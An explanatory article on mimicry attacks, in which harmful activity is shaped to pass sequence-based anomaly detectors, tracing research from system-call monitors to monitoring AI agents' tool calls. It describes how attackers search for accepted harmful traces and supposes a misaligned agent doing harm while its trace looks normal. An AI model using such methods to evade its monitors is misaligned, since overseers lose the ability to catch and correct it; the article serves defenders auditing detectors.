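# Mimicry attacks on sequence-based anomaly detectors, and what they mean for the oversight of AI agents

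## What is a mimicry attack, and why does it matter for AI agents?

A mimicry attack is harmful computer activity designed so that a monitor trained to recognize normal activity classifies it as normal. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the idea for monitors of ordinary programs, such as mail clients. Researchers have since built similar monitors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, sending messages and operating other software. This raises the questions of how much of the earlier security research applies to overseeing AI agents, and whether an agent with aims its developers never intended could do harm while its record of actions stayed statistically normal.

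A burglar could carry out a mimicry attack on a night guard who watches an office building through cameras too blurred to show faces. After a few weeks, the guard knows that the cleaners arrive at ten, fetch their cart, go through the rooms floor by floor and leave by the back door with the rubbish. The guard would immediately notice a stranger who climbed in through a window and headed straight for the filing room. But if the burglar arrives at ten, pushes a cart through the same rooms in the same order and carries the files out in a rubbish bag, the guard sees nothing unusual and records a normal night.

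A thief posing as a cleaner needs to know the cleaners' routine, and that routine has to give him a chance to steal the files. If the cleaners never enter the room where the files are kept, knowing the routine doesn't help. Much of the argument about mimicry, for both programs and AI agents, is about how often an attacker's goal can't be reached through behavior that looks normal.

### Known attacks and unusual behavior

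Intrusion detection means monitoring a computer or network for signs that someone is breaking its security rules, or is about to. This definition comes from *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Besides break-ins, Radack's causes of incidents include legitimate users who misuse their privileges and accidents, such as when a user mistypes an address and tries to connect to the wrong system. Wagner and Soto compare a detection system to a burglar alarm, which is useful only once someone has got past the walls.

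System calls are a natural choice for a detector to monitor on a single computer, because most of the actions a defender fears require them. A program cannot open a file or send data over a network by itself. It has to ask the operating system, and each such request is a system call. The sequence of calls recorded during one run of a program is its trace. An attacker who controls a program but makes no system calls can still corrupt what the program computes, but Wagner and Soto judge that this does limited harm to the rest of the machine.

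Intrusion detectors use two main methods. Signature-based detection compares activity with a list of known attacks. It misses any attack not on the list, and Wagner and Soto call such schemes typically trivial to bypass, because a slightly altered attack no longer matches. Anomaly detection learns a normal profile from ordinary traces and raises an alarm when a new trace departs from it. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags harmless behavior that is unfamiliar.

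A sequence-based anomaly detector checks the order of actions. The best-known early design, by Forrest and colleagues, stores the short runs of system calls that occur in normal use and counts the unfamiliar runs in each new trace. It was inspired by the human immune system, which attacks what it does not recognize as part of the body, or "self". The term "mimicry" comes from this analogy, because a successful attack passes as self.

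A detector accepts some possible traces and raises an alarm on the rest. A mimicry attack is a trace that the detector accepts and that does the harm the attacker wants. Such an attack is possible only if the accepted traces include harmful ones, and the attacker must still find one. The defender wants the detector to accept as few traces as possible, but every harmless trace it rejects is a false alarm.

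### What an agent leaves behind

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own processes and use of tools to accomplish a task. Unlike a chatbot answering a question, an agent repeatedly plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts, until the task is finished or it needs to ask a person something. In Anthropic's example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip transcribes each one, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's expense system.

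The model only produces text. The harness, which NIST calls scaffolding, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, the tools and the work loop. To use an outside function, the model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software logs, has fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. One line in the trace of the receipts job might hold the time 14:02:07, a tool named "read_file", the name of a photo as the argument, and the text of the receipt as the result. Some researchers record more. In *TrajAD* (2026), a trace is the task instruction followed by a thought, an action and an observation for every step.

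An agent's tool calls are roughly equivalent to a program's system calls, which makes the older research relevant. Agent traces commonly run to tens or hundreds of steps, but they are quite repetitive. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced each step in twelve public datasets to a short label and needed only 6 to 42 different labels per dataset.

The resemblance has limits, though. The arguments to an agent's tool call can carry most of its meaning. For example, an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger may be calls to the same tool. Also, an operating system can record a program's system calls whether or not the program cooperates, whereas the log of an agent's session often comes from the agent's own software. *AgentSpy* (2026) criticizes detectors that read agents' trajectories because their results depend on the agent's cooperation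 and on a complete record.

### Why overseers want a cheap check

A person can supervise an agent by approving each action, but Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data consistent with this, from people supervising its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

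Experienced users still monitored the agent, interrupting it in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong, which only works if something draws their attention at the right moment. A person watching one session may notice problems unaided, but a company with thousands of sessions a day can't rely on that. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight will require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after release.

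One option is to have a second language model read every trace. That can work well, but each check requires a model run, which *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists as a drawback of several existing detectors, including *TrajAD*. A statistical check on the order of actions takes much less computation. Cho and colleagues build their profiles in milliseconds, and *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small model meant to score an agent's steps in real time. Commercial products have followed. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* that Google has a system called Agent Anomaly Detection, which watches for tool misuse and other suspicious behavior. A check that takes little computation can run on everything, and people or more compute-intensive models can review whatever it flags.

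The weak point is whatever it doesn't flag. If a harmful trace looks ordinary to the cheap check, nobody may ever read it.

### Who is doing the mimicking?

Three different adversaries come up in this discussion, and evidence about one of them doesn't automatically apply to the others.

Wagner and Soto studied an outsider who takes over a program. They divide such an attack into a penetration phase, when the attacker gains control, and an exploitation phase, when the attacker uses that control to do damage. Most anomaly detectors look for the damage. Wagner and Soto assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of any popular product will leak, and can roughly predict the normal profile, since the same software behaves much the same on similar machines. They also assume that the attacker can gain control without leaving a mark in the trace, though they admit this is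 not always true. Research on mimicry is about adaptive attackers, who know about the detector and adjust to it.

An outsider can also hijack an agent without breaking into any software, by planting instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. One success per model is a low threshold given the number of attempts, and the models differed sharply in how often they were hijacked, but the result shows that hijacking is a real problem. A hijacker has less control than someone who controls a program outright, because the hijacker only writes text and the agent's own model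 still chooses the tool calls.

A misaligned agent involves no outside attacker, because the model itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate category of risk, in which even an uncompromised model may threaten security. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, compares such an agent to a corrupt employee, since its access is authorized and it could get what it wants through steps that are each permitted. The institute also calls this insider "entirely invisible to conventional detection mechanisms", which is a much stronger claim than the comparison supports. Authorized access gets an agent past a permissions check, but it would take separate evidence to show that the agent's sequence of actions would also look normal.

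Classic mimicry research studies attackers who take over programs, and security research on agents has mostly dealt with hijacking and other outside interference. The survey *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists five classes of adversary for agent systems, from malicious website authors to careless or hostile developers. Each is a person or a service under an attacker's control, never the model itself. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

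The concept of a mimicry attack could need substantial adaptation to fit a misaligned agent. When an outsider takes over a program, the detector has learned its profile of normal behavior from traces recorded before the takeover. With a misaligned agent, there may be no such earlier period, because the detector's training traces may have come from the same model with the same aims.

### How to score a detector

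A detector can miss an attack or flag something harmless, and no single number captures both mistakes. Suppose an overseer runs a detector over 1,000 agent traces, of which 100 contain an attack. (The counts are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless traces | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traces that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The overseer can use recall to estimate how many attacks the detector misses, and precision to estimate how much of the time spent on alerts is wasted.

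Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites an earlier detector for agents that wrongly flagged 66.7% of benign traces. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector. In the table, one trace in ten is an attack, which is far more than most overseers should expect. The same detector would have lower precision where attacks were rarer.

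Most detectors give each trace a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless traces. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless trace, with ties counting half. The 100 attacks and 900 harmless traces above make 90,000 pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 81,000 of them, AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no overseer would tolerate, a high value doesn't guarantee a usable alarm.

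It also helps to check what a paper was trying to detect. Cho and colleagues report AUROC of up to 0.94 for predicting which agent runs will fail at their task, which is different from detecting attacks. They also use "precision" differently, to mean the share of random or shuffled sequences that their profile rejects.

Recall, precision and AUROC all depend on which attacks are in the test set. Wagner and Soto complained in 2002 that designers often tested their detectors on currently popular attacks, which had not been written to evade those detectors. They added that security against an attacker who adapts is much harder to measure. A detector with 80% recall on the popular attacks could still have near-zero recall on attacks adapted to evade it.

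## How does a detector learn what is normal?

Sequence-based anomaly detectors differ in what kind of pattern they store from normal traces, and this determines which unfamiliar traces they accept.

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiles a program by the order of its system calls over short stretches. This order is very consistent, because a program's code rarely changes and the calls sit at fixed places in it. Complete traces would make a poor profile because they hardly ever repeat exactly. The method ignores the arguments of each call, the timing, and whatever the program does between calls. The researchers tested it on privileged programs, which can access parts of the machine that ordinary users can't, to see how well such a simple profile would work.

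### Recording which calls follow which

Their worked example starts with a normal trace of eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

The mmap call maps a file into the program's memory, and getrlimit looks up how much of a resource the program may use. With a lookahead of three, the detector records which calls came one, two and three places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
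|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |
| close | | | |

Suppose a later run is identical except that its fourth call is open instead of mmap. The detector looks up every pair of calls in the new trace and finds four that are missing from the table:

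- The first open has another open three places later.
- The read has an open two places later.
- The new open has an open directly after it.
- The new open has getrlimit two places later.

The trace contains 18 pairs, because each of the first five calls has three later calls within reach, the sixth has two, the seventh one and the last none. The mismatch rate is therefore 4 out of 18, or 22%. In general, a trace of *L* calls with a lookahead of *k* contains *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) pairs.

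The changed call belongs to six pairs, and two of them passed. These were an open directly after an mmap and an mmap three places after an open. They passed because both occurred elsewhere in the normal trace, and the table doesn't record where in the trace a pair occurred.

### The sendmail experiment

Forrest and colleagues then built a profile of sendmail, a large Unix program that sends and receives mail. They wrote 112 messages to cover as many normal variations as they could think of, including long messages, bursts of mail, forwarding and bounced mail. Sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls while handling them. With a window of six calls, the profile needed only about 1,500 entries, each a pair of calls at a particular distance. Almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000 calls. A small profile matters because the detector would have nothing to flag if the program normally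 produced every possible pattern.

They compared the profile with traces of other programs, of attacks and of a fault. The print program lpr had a profile of its own. These are the results for a window of six:

| Trace | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|
| Other programs (file listing, file transfer, web server and others) | 4.8% to 32.1% |
| Successful attacks on sendmail | 0.3% to 4.2% |
| Successful attack on lpr | 1.4% |
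| Failed attacks on sendmail | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail-forwarding loop (a fault with no attacker) | 1.8% |

The other programs were easy to tell apart from sendmail. The attacks stood out less, because most of what an attacked program does is still ordinary. The forwarding loop, in which two accounts pass the same message back and forth, had a much higher mismatch rate than the least visible attack, so a threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged the loop.

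The experiment couldn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms, because the team added the new pattern to the profile whenever an ordinary message produced a mismatch. Normal mail was therefore guaranteed to score zero.

Forrest and colleagues also listed attacks that they expected their method to miss. In a race-condition attack, an intruder seizes a file that a privileged program has just created, before the program restricts access to it. If the program doesn't notice an error, it goes on making its usual calls. An intruder who logs in with someone else's account is also unlikely to disturb the traces of privileged programs, so neither attacker needs to disguise anything. For other attacks, the method works only if exploiting a security hole produces some unusual short sequence of calls. The attacks they ran did produce such sequences, but whether an attack does so depends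 on the attacker as well as on the program.

### From pairs to whole windows

Two years later, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) replaced the pairs with exact windows of ten consecutive calls. Sendmail's profile became a list of 1,318 windows. Exact windows are stricter than pairs. Suppose the normal traces are "a b c", "f b d" and "a e d". The pair method accepts the new trace "a b d", because each of its pairs has occurred at the same distance in a normal trace. A detector with exact windows of three rejects it, because the three calls have never occurred together.

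Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguish normal behavior from legal behavior. A program that runs out of disk space may execute error-handling code written for that case. This is legal, but they wanted the detector to flag it because it points to a problem. A profile that covered every legal path would accept more than the program usually does and give an attacker more ways to avoid detection.

The team also measured false alarms in real use, on lpr at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After training on 700 print jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data halved the rate. Some of these alarms were useful. When the team trained on the first 700 jobs in order, the detector raised six false alarms, three of them from attempts to print on a machine where a missing file had probably prevented printing. The team called the results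 tentative because they had only one attack on lpr to test against.

The same version of lpr at the University of New Mexico produced a rather different profile. The two profiles shared only 141 sequences, which made up 40% of one and 29% of the other. This casts some doubt on Wagner and Soto's assumption that an attacker can roughly predict a profile from a similar machine, although an attacker might need only the shared sequences. Both profiles detected the lpr attack in almost the same way.

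Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter gave the exact-window method its usual name, stide (for "sequence time-delay embedding"), in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*. Their version counts how many of the last 20 windows were missing from the profile and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold. The attacks they had studied produced mismatches in clusters, so a threshold above one removes many false alarms caused by a single odd window. Such a threshold also makes the detector miss an attack that causes only isolated mismatches.

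### Why a profile accepts more than its examples

A detector that stores normal traces as a list of short windows can also accept traces it has never seen. Suppose it records every three-event window from two normal traces, "a b c d" and "x b c y". It will then accept "a b c y", which has never occurred, because "a b c" appears in the first trace and "b c y" appears in the second.

| Window length | Windows in the profile | Windows in "a b c y" | Result |
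|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ab, bc, cd, xb, cy | ab, bc, cy | Accepted |
| 3 | abc, bcd, xbc, bcy | abc, bcy | Accepted |
| 4 | abcd, xbcy | abcy | Flagged |

The new trace begins like the first example and ends like the second. Because both examples contain "b c", a detector with a window of three has no record of which beginning goes with which ending. A window of four is just long enough to include both the beginning and the ending.

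Some of this generalization is necessary. The detector should accept "a b c y" if the sequence is harmless and merely did not occur during training. But accepting it could be a serious mistake if the call "a" opens a confidential file and "y" sends data to a stranger. The detector cannot distinguish these cases because it has the same information in both.

Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?* used this idea to explain why stide's creators had needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data. Shorter windows missed one attack. Later researchers often used six as well without knowing why it worked, though one group had found that windows of two did just as well on its own data.

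Tan and Maxion define a minimal foreign sequence as one that never occurs in the training data, although every shorter sequence inside it does. In the example above, "a b c y" is a minimal foreign sequence of length four. Stide can detect such a sequence only if its window is at least as long as the sequence, because the parts that fit in a shorter window all occur in the training data.

They tested this on artificial data. The training stream had a million elements, about 98% of which repeated the same eight symbols in order. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of lengths two to nine into separate test streams and ran stide with windows of two to 15. Stide detected each sequence when the window was at least as long as the sequence, and missed it otherwise.

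Tan and Maxion then examined the original attack traces. In one sendmail attack trace, the only minimal foreign sequence had length six. Each of the ten other traces they tabulated contained one of length two. The number six therefore came from a single trace, and a much shorter window would have been enough for the others. Even with a window of six, that sequence causes only one mismatch. They add that nobody had shown that the attack caused this mismatch. It could have come from harmless behavior missing from the training data, in which case the famous detection was a false alarm.

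A defender can't work out the right window length from normal traces, because foreign sequences occur only in traces the detector hasn't yet checked. The shortest foreign sequence in the next attack might have a length of two or 20. An attack with no foreign sequences would go undetected at any window length.

### What longer windows cost

A detector with a longer window needs more training data. Sendmail's profile used 53 system calls, which could form about 22 billion sequences of length six and over 10^17 of length ten. Nearly all of these never occur, but the harmless ones that do occur take longer to collect when the window is longer. At MIT, Hofmeyr and colleagues found that profiles with short windows stopped growing sooner. Warrender and colleagues added training traces until new sequences became rare, and needed a much larger training set for length ten than for length six. Even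 with less training data, stide did slightly better on average at length six, possibly because shorter sequences generalize better.

Tan and Maxion write that an overlong window takes more computing power but doesn't reduce accuracy, which is true of detecting attacks but not of avoiding false alarms. Any window that contains an unseen shorter sequence is itself unseen. So if a single mismatch raises an alarm and the training data stay the same, a longer window flags every trace that a shorter one did and may flag others, including harmless ones. When the window is as long as the whole trace, the detector accepts only exact repeats of its training examples. Profiles of an AI agent's tool calls, such as the automata of Cho and colleagues, involve the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

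### Adding probabilities

Stide treats a sequence that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a million times. A Markov chain, which Forrest and colleagues had suggested as a possible next step, takes frequency into account. In its simplest form, it records how likely each call is to follow the current one, so a trace with an improbable step looks suspicious even if every step occurred in training.

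A simple Markov chain still accepts "a b c y". In the two normal traces, "a" is the first call half the time, "b" always follows "a", "c" always follows "b", and "y" follows "c" half the time. The probability of "a b c y" is therefore ½ × 1 × 1 × ½ = ¼. The two normal traces also have a probability of ¼ each, so the chain can't distinguish the new trace from the normal ones.

Probabilities help a detector when an attack consists of rare pieces. Tan and Maxion ran a detector based on Markov models on the same artificial streams as stide, and it detected every inserted sequence, even when its window was shorter than the sequence. They had built those sequences from pieces that each made up at most 0.5% of the training data. A foreign sequence built from common pieces would have been much harder for the Markov detector to detect.

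Treating rare sequences as suspicious worked badly on real programs. Warrender and colleagues tested a variant called t-stide, which also counts a window as a mismatch if it made up less than 0.001% of the training data. It consistently performed worse than the other methods they compared. A few very common sequences dominated some of the traces, which made other normal sequences look rare.

The most elaborate method in the comparison was the hidden Markov model. It assumes that the program is always in one of several states that the trace doesn't show directly. Each state has its own probabilities for which call the program makes and which state comes next. Training repeatedly goes through the normal traces, adjusting these probabilities until the model fits the traces well. The detector then flags a call that the model could have produced only through a very unlikely step.

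Hidden states let a model generalize in a different way. If a program made the same call one, three or four times in a row during training, a hidden Markov model will probably accept two in a row, whereas stide would report at least some mismatches. In the data that Warrender and colleagues studied, such mismatches were always false alarms. But one state may stand for several points in a program's run, so the model may accept a sequence whose beginning and ending don't belong together, which is the "a b c y" problem again.

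Across the programs Warrender and colleagues tested, hidden Markov models and stide could each detect 96.9% of the attacks on average, missing only two traces of a doctored login program. The hidden Markov models had the best overall accuracy, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, while each of the other methods took a few hours. False-positive rates varied more between programs than between methods. The researchers concluded that what a detector records matters more than how it analyzes the recording. Most of the programs had only one kind of attack to detect, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the large differences between programs are harder to dismiss.

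The false-positive rates in that comparison are per window or per call. A trace is often about a thousand calls long, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean roughly one false alarm per trace. Warrender and colleagues say that a practical detector needs a rate well below that.

### Learning on a live machine

The detectors above only raise an alarm. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delay* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes one that acts by itself, called pH, which Wagner and Soto later evaded. The name is short for "process homeostasis", after the way organisms keep their internal conditions stable. pH monitors every program on a Linux machine and slows down those that behave unusually. *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis* (Somayaji, 2002) explains that the delay doubles with each additional anomaly among the program's recent calls. A single false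 alarm therefore causes a barely noticeable pause, while a cluster of anomalies can stall an attack long enough for its network connection to time out. If a program has behaved strangely enough, pH also imposes a two-day delay whenever that program tries to start another.

pH went back to the pairs of 1996, with a window of nine calls. On a system with 200 different calls, there are 320,000 possible pairs within that window, compared with about 5 × 10^20 possible exact sequences. Pairs are faster to check, and a profile made of them can settle sooner because it generalizes more. Somayaji acknowledges that this also makes abnormal behavior more likely to fit the profile.

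A detector that learns on a live machine also needs a rule for when to stop learning. By default, pH waits until a program's total number of calls is more than four times what it was when the last new pair appeared. If a further week then passes without a new pair, pH starts to enforce the profile. Somayaji ran pH on a home computer for 22 days, with the one-week wait shortened to two days. At the end, fewer than a third of the 528 programs had a settled profile, and complicated programs such as the Mozilla web browser never reached one. Somayaji had to overrule pH about twice a day.

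If a detector learns on a live machine, an attack could also become part of its profile. The 2000 paper on pH calls this an ongoing risk. In their study of lpr, Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the one attack they knew about, because it required a far larger burst of print jobs than they ever saw in normal use. They had no such test for unknown attacks.

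## What did the first mimicry attacks show?

A detector with short windows accepts some traces that never occurred in training, such as "a b c y" in the earlier example. In 2002 two groups of researchers independently showed that some of these traces could do serious damage. Wagner and Drew Dean had sketched the idea in 2001, and Somayaji, who built pH, thought that evading pH might be possible in principle but would be difficult in practice. Wagner and Soto showed how to check by computer whether a detector can be evaded this way, so a defender can use their method to audit a detector before an attacker does.

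### When accepted traces include harmful ones

Wagner and Soto describe a detector by the set of all traces it accepts, which they call *A*. A second set, *M*, contains all the traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

*A* ∩ *M* ≠ ∅

Any trace in the overlap achieves the attacker's goal without raising an alarm. If the overlap is empty, no attacker can achieve the goal without raising an alarm.

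Deciding what belongs in *M* is the difficult part. An attacker can usually reach the same goal in many ways, so Wagner and Soto start with a known attack and add every variant that, by their rules, has the same effect. The detector ignores the arguments of each call, so a trace belongs in *M* if it would do the harm with the right arguments, even though a harmless session might produce the same list of calls.

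### Why a computer can check for an overlap

A program can repeat calls indefinitely, so both sets can be infinite, and a computer can't go through the traces one by one. It doesn't have to if both sets are regular languages. In computer science, a language is a set of sequences, and it is regular if a machine with a fixed number of states can decide which sequences belong to it. The machine reads a sequence one item at a time, and its current state is its only memory of what came before.

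A detector with fixed windows is a machine of this kind. With a window of six, whether it accepts the next call depends only on that call and the previous five. The machine for *M* records how much of the attack has already happened.

The two normal traces from the earlier example, "a b c d" and "x b c y", show how the check works. Suppose again that "a" opens a confidential file and "y" sends data to a stranger, so the harmful traces are those with "y" after "a". Suppose also that the attacker takes over after the program's first three calls.

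| Calls so far | Confidential file open? | Next call allowed, window of three | Next call allowed, window of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | Yes | d or y | d |
| x b c | No | d or y | y |

The computer runs the two machines side by side and explores every combination of states they can reach together. With a window of three, it reaches a combination in which the file is open and the detector allows "y". The sets therefore overlap, and the path to that combination is the attack. With a window of four, the detector allows "y" only when the file is not open. Neither detector allows any further calls after "d" or "y", so the search ends there, and its result proves that the longer window rules out this particular harm.

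The number of combinations is at most the number of states in one machine times the number in the other. In Wagner and Soto's experiment, the detector had a few thousand states and the attack about half a dozen, and the search took less than a second. The method also works for detectors that tolerate a few mismatches, because a machine can use extra states to count them. For a rule based on mismatches among the last 20 windows, the machine must record where each mismatch occurred, which multiplies the number of states by 60,460 but keeps it finite.

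### What the attacker must know and control

Only the detector and the attacker's goal determine whether an overlap exists. The attacker's ability to use it depends on Wagner and Soto's three assumptions: the attacker knows how the detector works, can predict most of the normal profile, and can take control of the program without raising an alarm.

The first two allow an attacker to run the same search as an auditor. The attacker's copy of the profile can be incomplete, as long as the real detector accepts everything in it. The search will then miss some possible attacks, but the ones it finds will still work. Wagner and Soto did not test how well an attacker could predict a profile from similar machines.

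The third assumption is that the attack goes undetected before its disguised part begins. In many break-ins, the attacker feeds a program an input that overwrites part of its memory and makes it run the attacker's code. The overwriting doesn't involve a system call, so a detector that records only system calls can't observe it. But the program may make unusual calls while processing the input, and the detector can observe those.

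### The file-server experiment

Wagner and Soto tested pH because it was the only working detector they found with downloadable source code. The version they tested used a window of six. A newer version with a window of nine came out before they published, but they did not test whether it was harder to evade.

They trained pH on wuftpd, a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days on a machine with no network connection. They then picked a published exploit (code that takes advantage of a security hole) more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it in its original form.

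The first search found no overlap between variants of the exploit and the traces the detector accepted, so up to this point the detector had worked as its designers hoped. The exploit used three calls that no accepted trace could contain, and any variant that included one of them would cause a mismatch.

Wagner and Soto then considered what else would satisfy the attacker. The original exploit opened a command prompt with full control of the machine. They replaced the three calls by hand with a different action that would give the attacker similar power. This time the search found a trace that the detector would accept. Once they had written the software, the process took a few hours.

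To check the result, they ran the new trace through stide, which is stricter than pH, using the profile from the same training. Stide reported zero mismatches, so a lower alarm threshold would have made no difference, and pH would have found no anomalies and imposed no delay.

The accepted trace was well over a hundred calls long, and the server had almost certainly never produced it during training. If it hadn't, the trace must contain what Tan and Maxion call a minimal foreign sequence. That sequence must be longer than six calls, because every six-call window in the trace matched one that stide had stored from training.

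After the first search, an auditor could truthfully have reported that no variant of the exploit would get past pH. The report would have been misleading, because *M* contained only variants of one exploit, while a real attacker would use any sequence that achieved the same outcome. *Automated discovery of mimicry attacks* later addressed this by describing the attacker's goal as an unsafe state of the operating system and searching for any accepted sequence that produces it. The auditor still has to specify which states are unsafe, but doesn't have to guess how an attacker would reach them.

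### A second team with the same result

A month before Wagner and Soto presented their paper, Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, described a method for finding an anomaly detector's weaknesses and altering common attacks to exploit them. They showed that altered versions of real attacks could fall into stide's blind spot for foreign sequences longer than its window. According to Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, this work grew out of Tan and Maxion's study of window lengths.

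Wagner and Soto found their accepted trace, which fell into the same blind spot, by searching the traces that the detector accepts, whereas Tan, Killourhy and Maxion started from what they knew about stide's limits. Wagner and Soto call the other team's treatment much more thorough than the earlier sketches of the idea, and say its results agree with theirs.

This agreement makes it unlikely that the result was a quirk of one file server or one search program. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of detector, because stide and pH both derive from the method Forrest and colleagues published in 1996. Wagner and Soto expected their approach to work on hidden Markov models and several other designs too, but they couldn't obtain the code to test this.

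### Alarms during the break-in

Wagner and Soto started their search at the moment the attacker gains control. They included the last five calls the server made before that moment, so they checked the transition from the program's own calls to the attacker's, but not the rest of the break-in.

Later experiments tested stide and pH on complete attacks against four Unix programs, and in all four the break-in itself caused mismatches. An attacker has much less freedom during the break-in, because the program is still running its own code in response to strange input. To change the system calls it makes, the attacker would have to exploit the security hole differently or find another one.

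The effect varied a lot between attacks. In an attack on traceroute, a program that maps the route to another computer, the break-in caused only 8% of stide's mismatches, so an attacker who perfectly disguised everything after it would have removed nearly all of them. In an attack on a later version of wuftpd, the break-in caused 73% of the mismatches. If the rest of each attack had kept its length and caused no mismatches, stide's mismatch rate would still have been between about 3% and 25%, depending on the program.

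These results cast doubt on the third assumption, including for the server program that Wagner and Soto had used. They matter especially for pH, because a cluster of mismatches during the break-in could delay an attack for days before its disguised part began.

It is less clear that a defender would have noticed the break-ins in practice. The profiles came from only five to ten kinds of normal use per program, so some of the mismatches may have come from harmless behavior missing from the training data. Ordinary use also causes mismatches, so a break-in stands out only if it causes noticeably more. Checking whether it does requires mismatch rates for new, harmless traces as well as for attacks.

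### How large is the risk?

Wagner and Soto acknowledged the limits of their experiment. They did not turn their accepted trace into a working attack or run it against a machine that pH was protecting. They tested one exploit against one program, on one operating system in its default configuration, with one detector. They also did not measure how much skill such an attack takes, or what share of security holes would give an attacker enough control and enough room for the attack code. They described their evidence as "enough to establish the presence of a risk" but not enough to assess its size.

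A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a detector rejects every harmful trace. Wagner and Soto's counterexample holds even though they didn't train the detector on uploads or failed logins. Training on those too would only have added sequences to its profile, so it would still have accepted the trace. But a profile built on a server with a different history might lack some of the sequences in the trace, which would then cause mismatches.

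The size of the risk is much harder to judge. Inoue and Somayaji point out that a mimicry attack on stide requires the attacker to run their own code inside the program. They reviewed the attacks in the 1996 study by Forrest and colleagues and concluded that only one could reasonably have become a mimicry attack. Most of the others exploited programming errors or risky features that the program didn't need. In one case, the attacker tricked sendmail into writing a message over a file it should not have touched. Such an attacker controls the program's input, but the program's own code still determines which calls it makes.

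Somayaji designed pH, so he is not a neutral judge of how much mimicry matters, but it is easy to check how the old attacks worked. A bigger problem is that the people who wrote those attacks had no such detector to evade. Attackers who expect one can look for security holes that allow full control and ignore the rest, so the share of their attacks that could be disguised may be higher than it was for the old attacks.

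*Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* gives another reason to think the risk is small, because every attack trace in its experiments contained many minimal foreign sequences. An attacker would have to hide all of them to evade stide. This should discourage some attackers, but the count applies to attacks in their original form. An attacker may be able to reach a similar goal with a very different trace. Wagner and Soto's exploit also set off pH at first, but after they changed its goal, it produced no mismatches.

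A lack of mimicry attacks outside the laboratory would be weak evidence that they are hard to carry out. Inoue and Somayaji observe that anomaly detectors never became nearly as common as virus scanners or firewalls, and they blame the need for training and the expectation of false alarms more than mimicry. Few attackers would therefore have encountered such a detector or had any reason to disguise their system calls.

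## How did defenders respond, and did it work?

Wagner and Soto's attack got past pH because the detector ignored almost everything about a system call except its name and the calls around it. Most responses gave the detector more information about each call, so that fewer harmful traces would fit the normal profile. They made some attacks impossible and others much harder. But they also required more computing time or training data, or raised more false alarms, and researchers later found ways past some of them.

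### Checking the arguments

A detector that ignores arguments can't distinguish opening a holiday photo from opening a file of passwords, because both are the same call. *Anomalous System Call Detection* (Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, 2006) describes a detector that ignores the order of the calls and checks the arguments of each one instead. Some detectors for AI agents now check the arguments of tool calls too.

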